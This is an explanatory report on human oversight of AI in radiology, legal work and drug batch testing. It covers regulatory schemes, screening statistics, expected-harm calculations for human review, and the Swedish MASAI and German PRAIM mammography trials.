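# Human-in-the-loop AI in radiology, legal analysis and pharmaceutical testing

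## What radiologists, lawyers and drug testers do, and where AI comes in

In human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence, software does part of a job and a person must act on its output, or approve it, before it takes effect. This is common in professions where a mistake can do serious harm, including radiology, law and drug testing. A radiologist signs the report on a scan, a lawyer signs the brief that goes to court, and a quality professional releases each batch of a drug for sale. If one of them misses an error, a patient may go untreated for cancer, a client may lose a case, or a pharmacy may sell a harmful drug.

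The software comes in two broad kinds, classifiers and generative AI. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples so that it can sort new ones, for instance into X-rays with and without a suspicious spot. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text in response to a request. Most of it runs on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Radiologists took up classifiers years ago, lawyers mostly use LLMs, and European drug regulators propose to treat the two very differently.

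### From scan request to signed report

A doctor who suspects a blood clot in a patient's lung requests a scan and notes the reason. A technologist positions the patient, runs the scanner and checks that the images are usable. The images then go to a digital worklist. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting medical images, opens them, compares them with the patient's earlier scans and dictates a report that gives the findings and then a short conclusion. The radiologist signs the report, and the requesting doctor decides on treatment.

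By late 2026 vendors sold AI for nearly every one of these steps. The engineer René Vidal told Eadicicco, in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, that software can build a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so that a hospital sees more patients in a day. Other programs screen incoming scans for emergencies such as bleeding in the brain and move those scans up the worklist. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital deployment in which this reordering cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for scans that showed a clot in the lung. While the radiologist reads, software can mark suspicious areas, attach a confidence score, take measurements and fetch earlier examinations for comparison.

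How much of the report AI can write is less settled. Vidal thought that software that fills in reports automatically was probably still far off, but Rad AI, a company co-founded by the former emergency radiologist Jeff Chang, already sells a tool that generates the conclusions section. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the tool is meant to save a radiologist close to an hour per shift, though this figure is the company's aim, not an independent measurement. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as writing a report. Summarizing findings in a conclusion is easier than composing the whole report from the images, which the review article describes as promising but early.

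The radiologist signs the report in every case. In the United States, payment rules reinforce this practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read.

### From a client's facts to a filed brief

A lawyer starts with the facts, which come from the client's account and from the contracts, letters and emails the client hands over. In a large dispute, a team may have to review many thousands of documents to find the relevant ones. The lawyer then does legal research, searching for statutes and earlier court decisions that apply to those facts. The lawyer writes up the answer in an internal memo and, if the matter goes to court, turns it into a brief, a written argument that cites the authorities for each point. Somebody checks the citations against the originals. A lawyer then signs and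 files the brief, and is responsible to the court for its contents.

Lawyers now use generative AI at almost every stage between the first interview and the signature. The Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed more than 1,500 professionals in over two dozen countries for its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). Among the legal professionals who already used generative AI, 80% used it for research, 74% for document review, 73% for summaries, 59% for drafting briefs or memos and 49% for drafting contracts. Some also reverse the usual order of checking and use AI to check their own work. One Australian paralegal, unsure of their own reading of judgments, told the Institute that AI was useful for confirming it.

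The characteristic failure is the hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis, which in a brief is often a citation to a court decision that does not exist. Large firms have this problem too. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), in its discussion of hallucinated citations, reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for submitting documents full of errors.

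### From sampling to batch release

Drug makers produce medicines in batches, each from one production run. Laboratory analysts test samples of the raw materials and the finished product against a specification, which lists every test and the range of acceptable results. Typical tests confirm that the substance is the right one, measure how much active ingredient it contains and check for impurities. A colleague reviews the data. If a result falls outside its range, or someone departs from the written procedure, the company investigates the cause. The quality unit, a department independent of production, then reviews the whole record and releases or rejects the batch. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person must certify the batch before release. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* lists the same step in the rules for animal medicines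 that took effect in July 2026.

In July 2025 European regulators published a draft of Annex 22, an addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), that would limit which AI drug manufacturers may use in critical applications. The copy at PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, defines these as uses with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For such uses the draft allows only models that are static, meaning that their parameters do not change during operation, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a camera system that grades each tablet as accept or reject. LLMs do not meet these requirements, and the regulators wrote that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications. Manufacturers may use them for other work if qualified staff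 confirm that the output is fit for its purpose.

The exclusion remains a proposal. The European Medicines Agency told industry representatives in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, according to its meeting notes (EMA, 2026). The agency held a workshop on possible guardrails for generative AI at the end of June. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in a trade journal, that no final text had appeared by 11 August and that the inspectors planned to deliver one in the last quarter of the year.

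For now, LLMs fit most easily into the paperwork around the tests. Drapeau distinguishes between asking a model to retrieve and summarise old investigations that may be related to a new one, so that a person can study them, and asking it to determine the probable root cause from the same records. A company would need far stronger evidence before relying on a model for the second task. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a manufacturer a warning letter for using AI-generated specifications and master production records (the standing instructions for making a drug) without adequate review by the quality unit. Drapeau says a company can divide the work between a person and a model, but a person must still sign for all of it.

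### Degrees of human involvement

A radiologist who edits and signs an AI-written conclusion is in the loop, because the requesting doctor receives nothing until the radiologist signs. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Worklist software works this way if it reorders scans automatically but the radiologist can still open any of them out of turn. In fully automatic operation, nobody monitors the individual decisions. The tablet camera would be fully automatic if the tablets it rejected dropped off the line with no one watching, even though the batch would still wait for the quality unit. A single workflow can therefore contain all three arrangements, so a claim that a hospital or factory "keeps a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies the step.

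The degree of human involvement also varies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model from the theory of computation, in which a machine pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results. In trivial monitoring, there are no real questions, and the person can only let the machine run or stop it. In endpoint action, there is exactly one real question, at the end, and the person makes the final choice. In involved interaction, there is more than one, and the person and machine pass the work back and forth.

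Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. It can offer the driver a single route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work through the journey with the driver, from choosing the destination onwards. Similarly, a lawyer who can only approve a finished brief or send it back has much less influence than one who chooses the arguments, asks for a draft and rewrites it. By the usual definition both lawyers are in the loop, because the brief cannot go out without them. Chiodo and colleagues would group the first lawyer's role with monitoring.

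An American lawyer in the Thomson Reuters survey drew a similar line for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The lawyer was happy to prompt a model and review the result, but thought a system that might act on the lawyer's behalf without that review went too far. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations used agentic AI.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

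Anyone who screens items for a rare problem, whether with software or by eye, can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the screener flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free items that the screener passes. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain the problem.

Suppose a clinic takes mammograms (breast X-rays) of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. A reader, human or machine, with a sensitivity of 80% finds 48 of the 60 cancers (0.80 × 60) and misses 12. If the reader's specificity is 98.5%, it also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 healthy women, or about 149.

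| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 149 | 197 |
| Passed | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 48 of the 197 flagged women, about one in four, have cancer. This doesn't mean the reader did badly. Healthy women outnumber the sick by more than 160 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Knowable Magazine makes the same point about uncommon diseases in general. If the prevalence were ten times higher, with 600 cancers, the same reader would find 480 of them and raise 141 false alarms, so more than three in four flagged women would have cancer.

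Overall accuracy is a poor guide when so few cases are positive. A program that labelled every mammogram clear would be correct 99.4% of the time and find no cancer, while the reader in the example is correct 98.4% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a lawyer looking for a few relevant emails in a large collection, or a camera looking for the occasional broken tablet.

### How far AI has spread

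The best count for radiology comes from the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) covers all 1,430 entries up to December 2025, of which the agency's radiology panel reviewed 1,094, or 76.5%. Authorizations averaged 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 and reached 331 in 2025. A later private tally, The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, lists 1,230 in radiology.

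These authorizations allow companies to sell the devices. Golshani and Joseph counted every entry separately, so an updated version of an old product counts again, and the list does not record how many hospitals use a device or how often. An authorization also does not mean that patients do better. 2 Minute Medicine summarises an analysis of 1,357 authorized devices in which researchers found only three that had been evaluated on patient-centered outcomes.

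Surveys have measured lawyers' actual use of AI, but their results differ because their questions and respondents differ. In 2025, all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave Bloomberg Law a breakdown of their technology used AI tools made for legal work. That figure doesn't show how many lawyers in those firms use the tools, and the firms reported that uptake lagged behind that of older software. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 individual lawyers used AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) uses a stricter measure and reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least weekly. The share who used it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Thomson Reuters found a lower figure, with 40% of organisations using generative AI, up from 22%, but its survey also covered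 accountants, risk managers and government staff. Lawyers who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the rise from year to year is more reliable than any single level.

Drug makers are further behind, or at least there is less evidence about them. Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* (2026) reports a survey of 157 industry professionals by the analytics firm GlobalData, in which 34% had AI in place for specific functions and another 25% were running pilots. The survey covers the whole business, including drug discovery and medical writing, so it doesn't show how common AI is in testing laboratories. Many projects stop at the pilot. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, mentions an estimated failure rate as high as 80%, though in a text that promotes its own guide to the problem.

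### Hinton's prediction and the number of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

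The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, gives a figure of about 10% over the last ten years. The periods differ and the article does not explain how Herpfer counted, so the ACR figure, which comes from a study by its own research institute, is more reliable. Training has expanded as well. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Hinton make the remark, cites a record 1,208 residency positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 that year, 9% more than the year before.

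Herpfer's explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures, and time saved on one task goes to the others. Demand has also grown, with case loads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The employment figures are therefore weak evidence about AI itself, since they cannot show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without it. They do refute the forecast about jobs, but the one about image reading has been more accurate. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds physicians at some of that work.

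## Which tasks need a human: severity, likelihood and detection of harm

Radiologists have kept their jobs, but that does not settle which of their tasks still need them. A hospital, law firm or drug maker has to decide this one task at a time. The usual case for keeping a person on a task runs as follows:

1. An error in the task would do severe harm.
2. The AI is likely to make such errors.
3. A person who checks the output catches enough of them to lower the expected harm.
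4. No cheaper safeguard does as well.
5. So the task needs a person.

### Objections to each premise

Most errors in these professions are much milder than the missed cancer or contaminated drug that people usually cite to defend the premise about severity. A misspelled word in a radiology report, or a measurement that is off by a millimetre, is unlikely to change the treatment. The objection that most errors do little harm is therefore correct, and severity has to be judged for a particular error in a particular task, not for medicine or law as a whole. But the objection doesn't apply to tasks in which a single error can be fatal, and some of those errors look trivial. If a report leaves out the word "no" before "bleeding", the patient may get the wrong treatment.

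The likelihood of harm becomes a weaker reason for human review as AI improves. If a program errs once in 100,000 items, the person checking it will spend nearly all their time confirming correct results. This objection holds where an organisation has measured the error rate on its own cases. An error rate measured elsewhere is less convincing, because the patients, scanners or documents may differ. The FDA notes in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) that a model's performance can change when new data differ from its training data.

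Even when errors are severe and likely, a human reviewer helps only by noticing them. Chiodo and colleagues list many reasons a reviewer may fail, including having too little time, not understanding the output, lacking the power to intervene or simply trusting the machine. They suspect that these failures are most common when the reviewer can only let the process run or stop it. Htin raises a harder problem in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. If a hospital buys a program because it detects pixel patterns that doctors cannot see, doctors can't check its findings by looking at the same image.

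This objection defeats any argument based on the assumption that the reviewer will succeed, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch nothing. A doctor who cannot see the pattern can order a different scan or a biopsy, and a lawyer who doubts a summary can read the original letter. The premise holds when the reviewer has an independent way to find the truth and enough time to use it.

The weakest premise is probably that no cheaper safeguard works as well as human review. A program can look up every citation in a brief within seconds, and laboratory software can refuse a result that an analyst enters in the wrong unit. But these checks only cover errors that somebody anticipated. Looking up a citation confirms that the court decision exists, but somebody still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. So automated checks usually replace only part of the checking a person would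 do.

The conclusion can also be too strong. If all four premises hold, a person must check something, but perhaps only a sample of the outputs or the instructions used to produce them. A law or payment rule may also require a person regardless of the calculation, as Medicare's rules do for scans.

### Calculating expected harm

A simple formula puts the premises together. For a single item:

**expected harm = likelihood × severity × chance the error goes undetected**

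Likelihood is the share of items in which the AI makes an error. Severity is the harm that one undetected error does, measured in a unit that can also express the cost of checking, such as money. The chance that an error goes undetected is 1 if nobody checks and 0.4 if a reviewer catches 60% of errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that an error has a severity of 100 and that review costs 0.1 per item on the same scale. If the AI makes one error in 200 items, the expected harm without review is 0.5 per item (100 ÷ 200). A reviewer who prevents 60% of that harm lowers it to 0.2, which saves 0.3 per item for a cost of 0.1. If the AI makes one error in 2,000 items, the same review saves only 0.03 per item, which is less than it costs.

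| AI error rate | Harm without review | Harm with review | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| 1 in 600 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The reviewer's skill and price are the same in the first row and the last, but the reviewer finds fewer errors as the AI improves. When the AI's error rate falls below one in 600, the review costs more than it saves.

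An organisation often doesn't know its error rate. If one in 200 and one in 2,000 seem equally probable, the average rate is 0.275%. At that rate, review saves 0.165 and is worth its cost. It then makes sense to review everything at first, record the errors, and stop reviewing if they turn out to be as rare as one in 2,000.

Reviewers also introduce errors by overruling outputs that were correct. Like false alarms in screening, these add up because most items have nothing wrong with them. Suppose the AI makes one error in 200, a mistaken correction does 10 units of harm and the reviewer makes one for every 100 correct outputs. This adds about 0.1 of expected harm per item and cuts the net benefit of review from 0.2 to 0.1. At two per 100, the benefit is almost gone. If a mistaken correction does as much harm as an AI error, the reviewer can afford only about one per 500 correct outputs. The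 full condition for a review to be worthwhile is:

**likelihood × severity × share of errors caught > cost of review + harm from mistaken corrections**

Other safeguards also affect whether a reviewer is worthwhile. Suppose the AI makes an error in one of every 200 items, and an automatic check costs 0.01 per item and catches half of these errors. Ignoring mistaken corrections, the check alone gives a net benefit of 0.24, slightly more than the reviewer's 0.2. If the reviewer then catches 60% of the remaining errors, this saves another 0.15, and adding the review is still worthwhile. But the automatic check has probably removed the errors that are easiest to catch. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the rest, the saving falls to 0.075 and the review is no longer worthwhile. To learn what a reviewer adds, a manager should therefore measure the reviewer's catch rate on errors that get past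 every other check.

### How regulators and judges weigh the same factors

Since 2005, drug makers have followed official guidance on weighing the severity, likelihood and detection of harm. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. The current version, EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some of the methods it lists rate detectability separately, while others include it in the probability of harm, since an error that someone catches in time does no harm.

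One of these methods is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process could fail. Companies often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. This resembles the expected-harm formula, but the scores are rankings, not measurements. A failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets the same result, 40, as one scored 2, 5 and 4, although the first might kill a patient and the second might only smudge a label. EMA warns that poorly designed scoring scales make the results subjective.

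Under the guideline, companies should also match the effort they put into controlling a risk to the size of that risk, and check whether the control creates new risks, as human review does when a reviewer makes a mistaken correction. They may not use a risk assessment to justify a practice that regulations forbid, so a European manufacturer can't use one to avoid having a Qualified Person certify each batch.

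The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies similar ideas to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It rates the risk of using a model by two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to a decision, compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence a company needs that the model works.

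The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants a model to decide which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence is high because the reaction is life-threatening, so the overall risk is high. In the second, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The consequence is high because the wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, but the system's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before release. The overall risk is therefore medium.

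No one reviews the camera's individual decisions in the second case. A separate measurement lowers the risk, which supports the objection that a safeguard need not be a person looking at the AI's output. Measuring a sample would probably expose a machine that underfilled every vial, but it would usually miss one bad vial among thousands. A model's influence also depends on how people use its output in practice. If a doctor makes the final decision but accepts every recommendation, the model has high influence even if the company's documents describe its output as advice.

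The guidance was still a draft on 24 August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

Also in August 2026, the agency's device centre published a similar scheme in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. One axis is the software's role, which can be to provide information, direct someone towards a particular action, act under a clinician's supervision or act fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. In MedTech Dive's example of how both axes matter, software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat by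 itself may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) matches the two axes to the probability and severity of harm. As software acts more independently, there is less oversight and an error is more likely to cause harm. If this is the reasoning, the scheme assumes that supervisors catch errors. Supervised software ranks below autonomous software on the first axis regardless of how good the supervisor is.

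The device paper also takes detectability into account. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, gives more detail. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Software that sent everyone to the emergency department would also count as harmful, much like a reviewer who overrules too often.

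The FDA says the device paper is for discussion only and is not even draft guidance. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require.

None of these schemes prescribes a form of human involvement for each level of risk. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes monitoring for low-risk systems, review of outputs for medium-risk ones, and final human authority for high-risk ones. In its worked example, a program that screens diabetics for eye disease gets a medium rating from its accuracy measures alone, although the framework elsewhere combines accuracy with the system's inherent risk. An organisation that copied the example would only monitor a highly accurate program, even if its rare errors were fatal. The framework also does not account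 for how well the reviewer performs, which determines whether review reduces harm.

American courts weigh the same factors when they decide whether someone was negligent. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it in 1947, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

**B < P × L**

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. The original dispute was also about whether a task needed a person. Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board, and concluded that the owner should have, at least during working hours.

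It is fairer to compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would actually prevent than with the whole risk. Read literally, the formula assumes that the precaution removes all of that risk. Suppose the AI in the earlier example makes one error in 800 items. P × L is then 0.125, more than the review's burden of 0.1, so skipping the review looks negligent. But the reviewer catches only 60% of the errors and so prevents 0.075 of harm, which is less than the burden.

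Htin doubts that courts can work out B for AI at all. If doctors cannot see what the program detects, the burden of verifying its output "effectively approaches infinity". Courts may then infer from the accident itself that someone must have neglected a precaution. Htin proposes tying B to steps that a court can verify, such as training reviewers on the system's failures, and collecting reports of AI failures so that P can be estimated from data. The claim about infinity goes too far when the doctor can order another test, because B is then roughly the price of that test. It is more convincing for findings that no other test can confirm in time.

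### Reversible errors and rare disasters

An error is less severe if someone can undo it before it does harm, because the only loss is the work of correcting it. There is also more time to catch it. A program that places a scan too low on the worklist does little damage if a radiologist notices within minutes, but nobody can take back an injection. So a person can often monitor reversible steps and intervene when necessary, while irreversible steps need approval in advance. In the device paper, Innolitics lists stopping for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action among the abilities that the FDA might test in AI agents. Someone still has to look for reversible errors, because they won't be corrected if nobody finds them.

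Rare disasters are harder to fit into the formula. An AI that makes one error in 200 items, with a severity of 100, has the same expected harm per item (0.5) as one that makes one error in two million, with a severity of one million. But there are good reasons to worry more about the second.

Ordinary testing can't confirm such a low error rate. If a program makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in two million would therefore take about six million trials without an error. If the true rate were one in 200,000, the expected harm would be 5 instead of 0.5, and a test on 10,000 items would probably not reveal the difference. An average also doesn't show whether anyone can survive the loss. A drug maker can pay for many spoiled batches, but one batch that kills patients may ruin it, and savings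 elsewhere don't make up for the deaths.

Software errors also tend to come in groups. Two radiologists will often miss different things, but a faulty program repeats its error on every similar image in every hospital that uses it. A risk calculation for a single item doesn't capture the combined harm, which may be large even if each error seems small.

This strengthens the case for human involvement, but not necessarily for checking every item. Reviewers are unlikely to be ready for a disastrous error so rare that most of them would never see it in their careers. They may do more good by approving changes to the software, watching for shifts in its results and having the authority to switch it off.

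### Four hard cases

A missed **filing deadline** can end a client's case whatever its merits, and often nobody can undo it. Because the harm is so severe, a lawyer should confirm the difficult decisions, which are which rule applies and which event the deadline runs from, such as the day the client received a letter. This check is a small burden compared with losing the case. Much of the remaining work is counting days and skipping holidays, which should be left to ordinary calendar software because it is more reliable than a lawyer. The firm can also make many of the remaining errors harmless by setting its own deadline a week early, since filing early usually has few drawbacks.

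The calculation seems to favour omitting human review for a routine contract clause, such as the one that gives the address for formal notices in a standard supply contract. If an error has a severity of 2 and the AI makes one in 200 contracts, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces expected harm by 0.006 per contract, but the review costs 0.1. The parties can also usually amend the clause later.

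The answer changes if a company copies the same wording into 5,000 contracts. An error in the template then has a severity of 10,000, and one review of the template saves 30. A lawyer should check the template carefully, and software can then compare each contract with it and flag differences. The company should do this before a dispute begins, because the side that benefits from a mistake has no reason to agree to an amendment.

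The size of the sample limits a sterility test more than the reader's accuracy does, so human review adds less protection than the severity of the harm suggests. Microbes in an injectable drug can kill. To check for them, analysts put samples from the batch in a nutrient liquid, wait about two weeks and look for growth. If 1% of the vials in a batch contain microbes and the laboratory tests 20 vials, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even a perfect reader would pass this batch most of the time, and adding a second reader would not change that. The manufacturer gains more from keeping the filling line clean and from having a person study the production records for signs of trouble, such as a torn glove or a failed air filter.

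The two ways of overruling this test also have different consequences. An analyst who wrongly dismisses growth as an accident in the laboratory may release a contaminated batch, while one who wrongly rejects a clean batch wastes it and perhaps delays some patients' treatment. A company can therefore let any one person stop a release but require an investigation and a second approval before anyone sets aside a positive result.

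The hardest of the four is a **clearly normal mammogram**. Suppose software picks out the images it rates least suspicious, and one in 2,000 of the women in this group has cancer. A radiologist with the sensitivity and specificity from the earlier screening example (80% and 98.5%) would find 0.8 cancers on average in every 2,000 of these images and recall about 30 healthy women for more tests. That is about 37 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with three when the same radiologist reads everyone's images.

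The real ratio could be lower, because radiologists may raise fewer false alarms on images that look clearly normal. It could be higher, because a cancer on an image that the software rates as normal is probably hard for a person to see. The harm from a missed cancer is partly reversible, since the next screening may find it, but the cancer may have spread by then.

Whether a radiologist should read these images depends on how much worse a late diagnosis is than 37 false alarms and 2,500 readings, and on what the radiologist would do with the time instead. It also depends on the estimate that one in 2,000 of these women has cancer. If the rate were one in 500, reading the images would produce only about nine false alarms per cancer found, and the case for doing so would be much stronger. To check the rate, a hospital has to track later diagnoses among all the women in this group, including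 those whose images no radiologist read.

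## Letting AI sort the work: what people no longer look at

Reading screening mammograms is tedious because there are many of them, they vary little, and only a few matter. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations a year may find only 25 or 30 cancers. Reviewing emails for a lawsuit and inspecting vials of an injectable drug are tedious in the same way. Tedious work can still be difficult. A small cancer in dense tissue, for example, is hard to see.

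These features also make the work suitable for AI sorting, in which software decides which items people look at, in what order, or how many people look at each one. Years of past work provide training examples, and new items mostly resemble old ones. Because few items matter, the software can set most aside and be right nearly every time.

The damage from a sorting error depends on what the software does with the item. If it only changes the order of a worklist, a radiologist reads the misplaced scan late. If it cuts the number of readers from two to one, there is no second reader to catch what the first one misses. If it discards the item, nobody sees it.

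Discarding an item by mistake is a characteristic failure of sorting, and it is hard to notice. People see false alarms and correct them, but nobody corrects or logs a wrongly discarded item. An organisation that counts only the errors its staff report will therefore conclude that the software almost never fails. The evidence arrives later, if at all, when a woman finds a lump or a patient reacts to a contaminated drug. To find these errors sooner, somebody has to deliberately check a sample of the discarded items.

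### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence on AI sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, which is the standard practice. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The software failed on 342 examinations, which went back to standard reading.

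The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or above. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after they had looked at the images unaided, but they could see the score from the start. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. However, a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who already expects to find nothing.

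The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are cancers that screening missed, along with some that grew too quickly for it to catch. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of women used to calculate these rates.

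| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and the number of false alarms was almost the same. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

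The trial's evidence that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers is weak. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and they did. Gommers acknowledged in remarks quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show that AI was better.

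Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and finding these early is a benefit. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and both groups had the same number of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

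In MASAI, at least one radiologist was supposed to read every examination, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for most women but did not test dropping both. Gommers likewise said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study does not support replacing health professionals. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of the AI's marks and scores. Sorting reduced the number of readings, but the marks and scores may account for most of the additional cancers detected.

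The radiologists' judgement still prevented many false alarms. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to call the women back unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

These results come from one country, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers, so results elsewhere may be worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published between 2015 and 2025, pools studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and gives an average AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a random woman with cancer higher than a random woman without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The review estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, which is why it recommends that each screening programme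 first test the software on its own patients. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI, according to Lund University.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, but it was not randomized. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a program that labels the least suspicious examinations "normal". If a radiologist passes an examination that the program rates as highly suspicious, its "safety net" alert asks the radiologist to look again. Two radiologists still read every woman's images, and the AI group consisted of women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

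Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%, while calling back about the same share of women. This comparison is less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the software, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the normal-labelled examinations with the AI program and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the increase remained when they used several other methods. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

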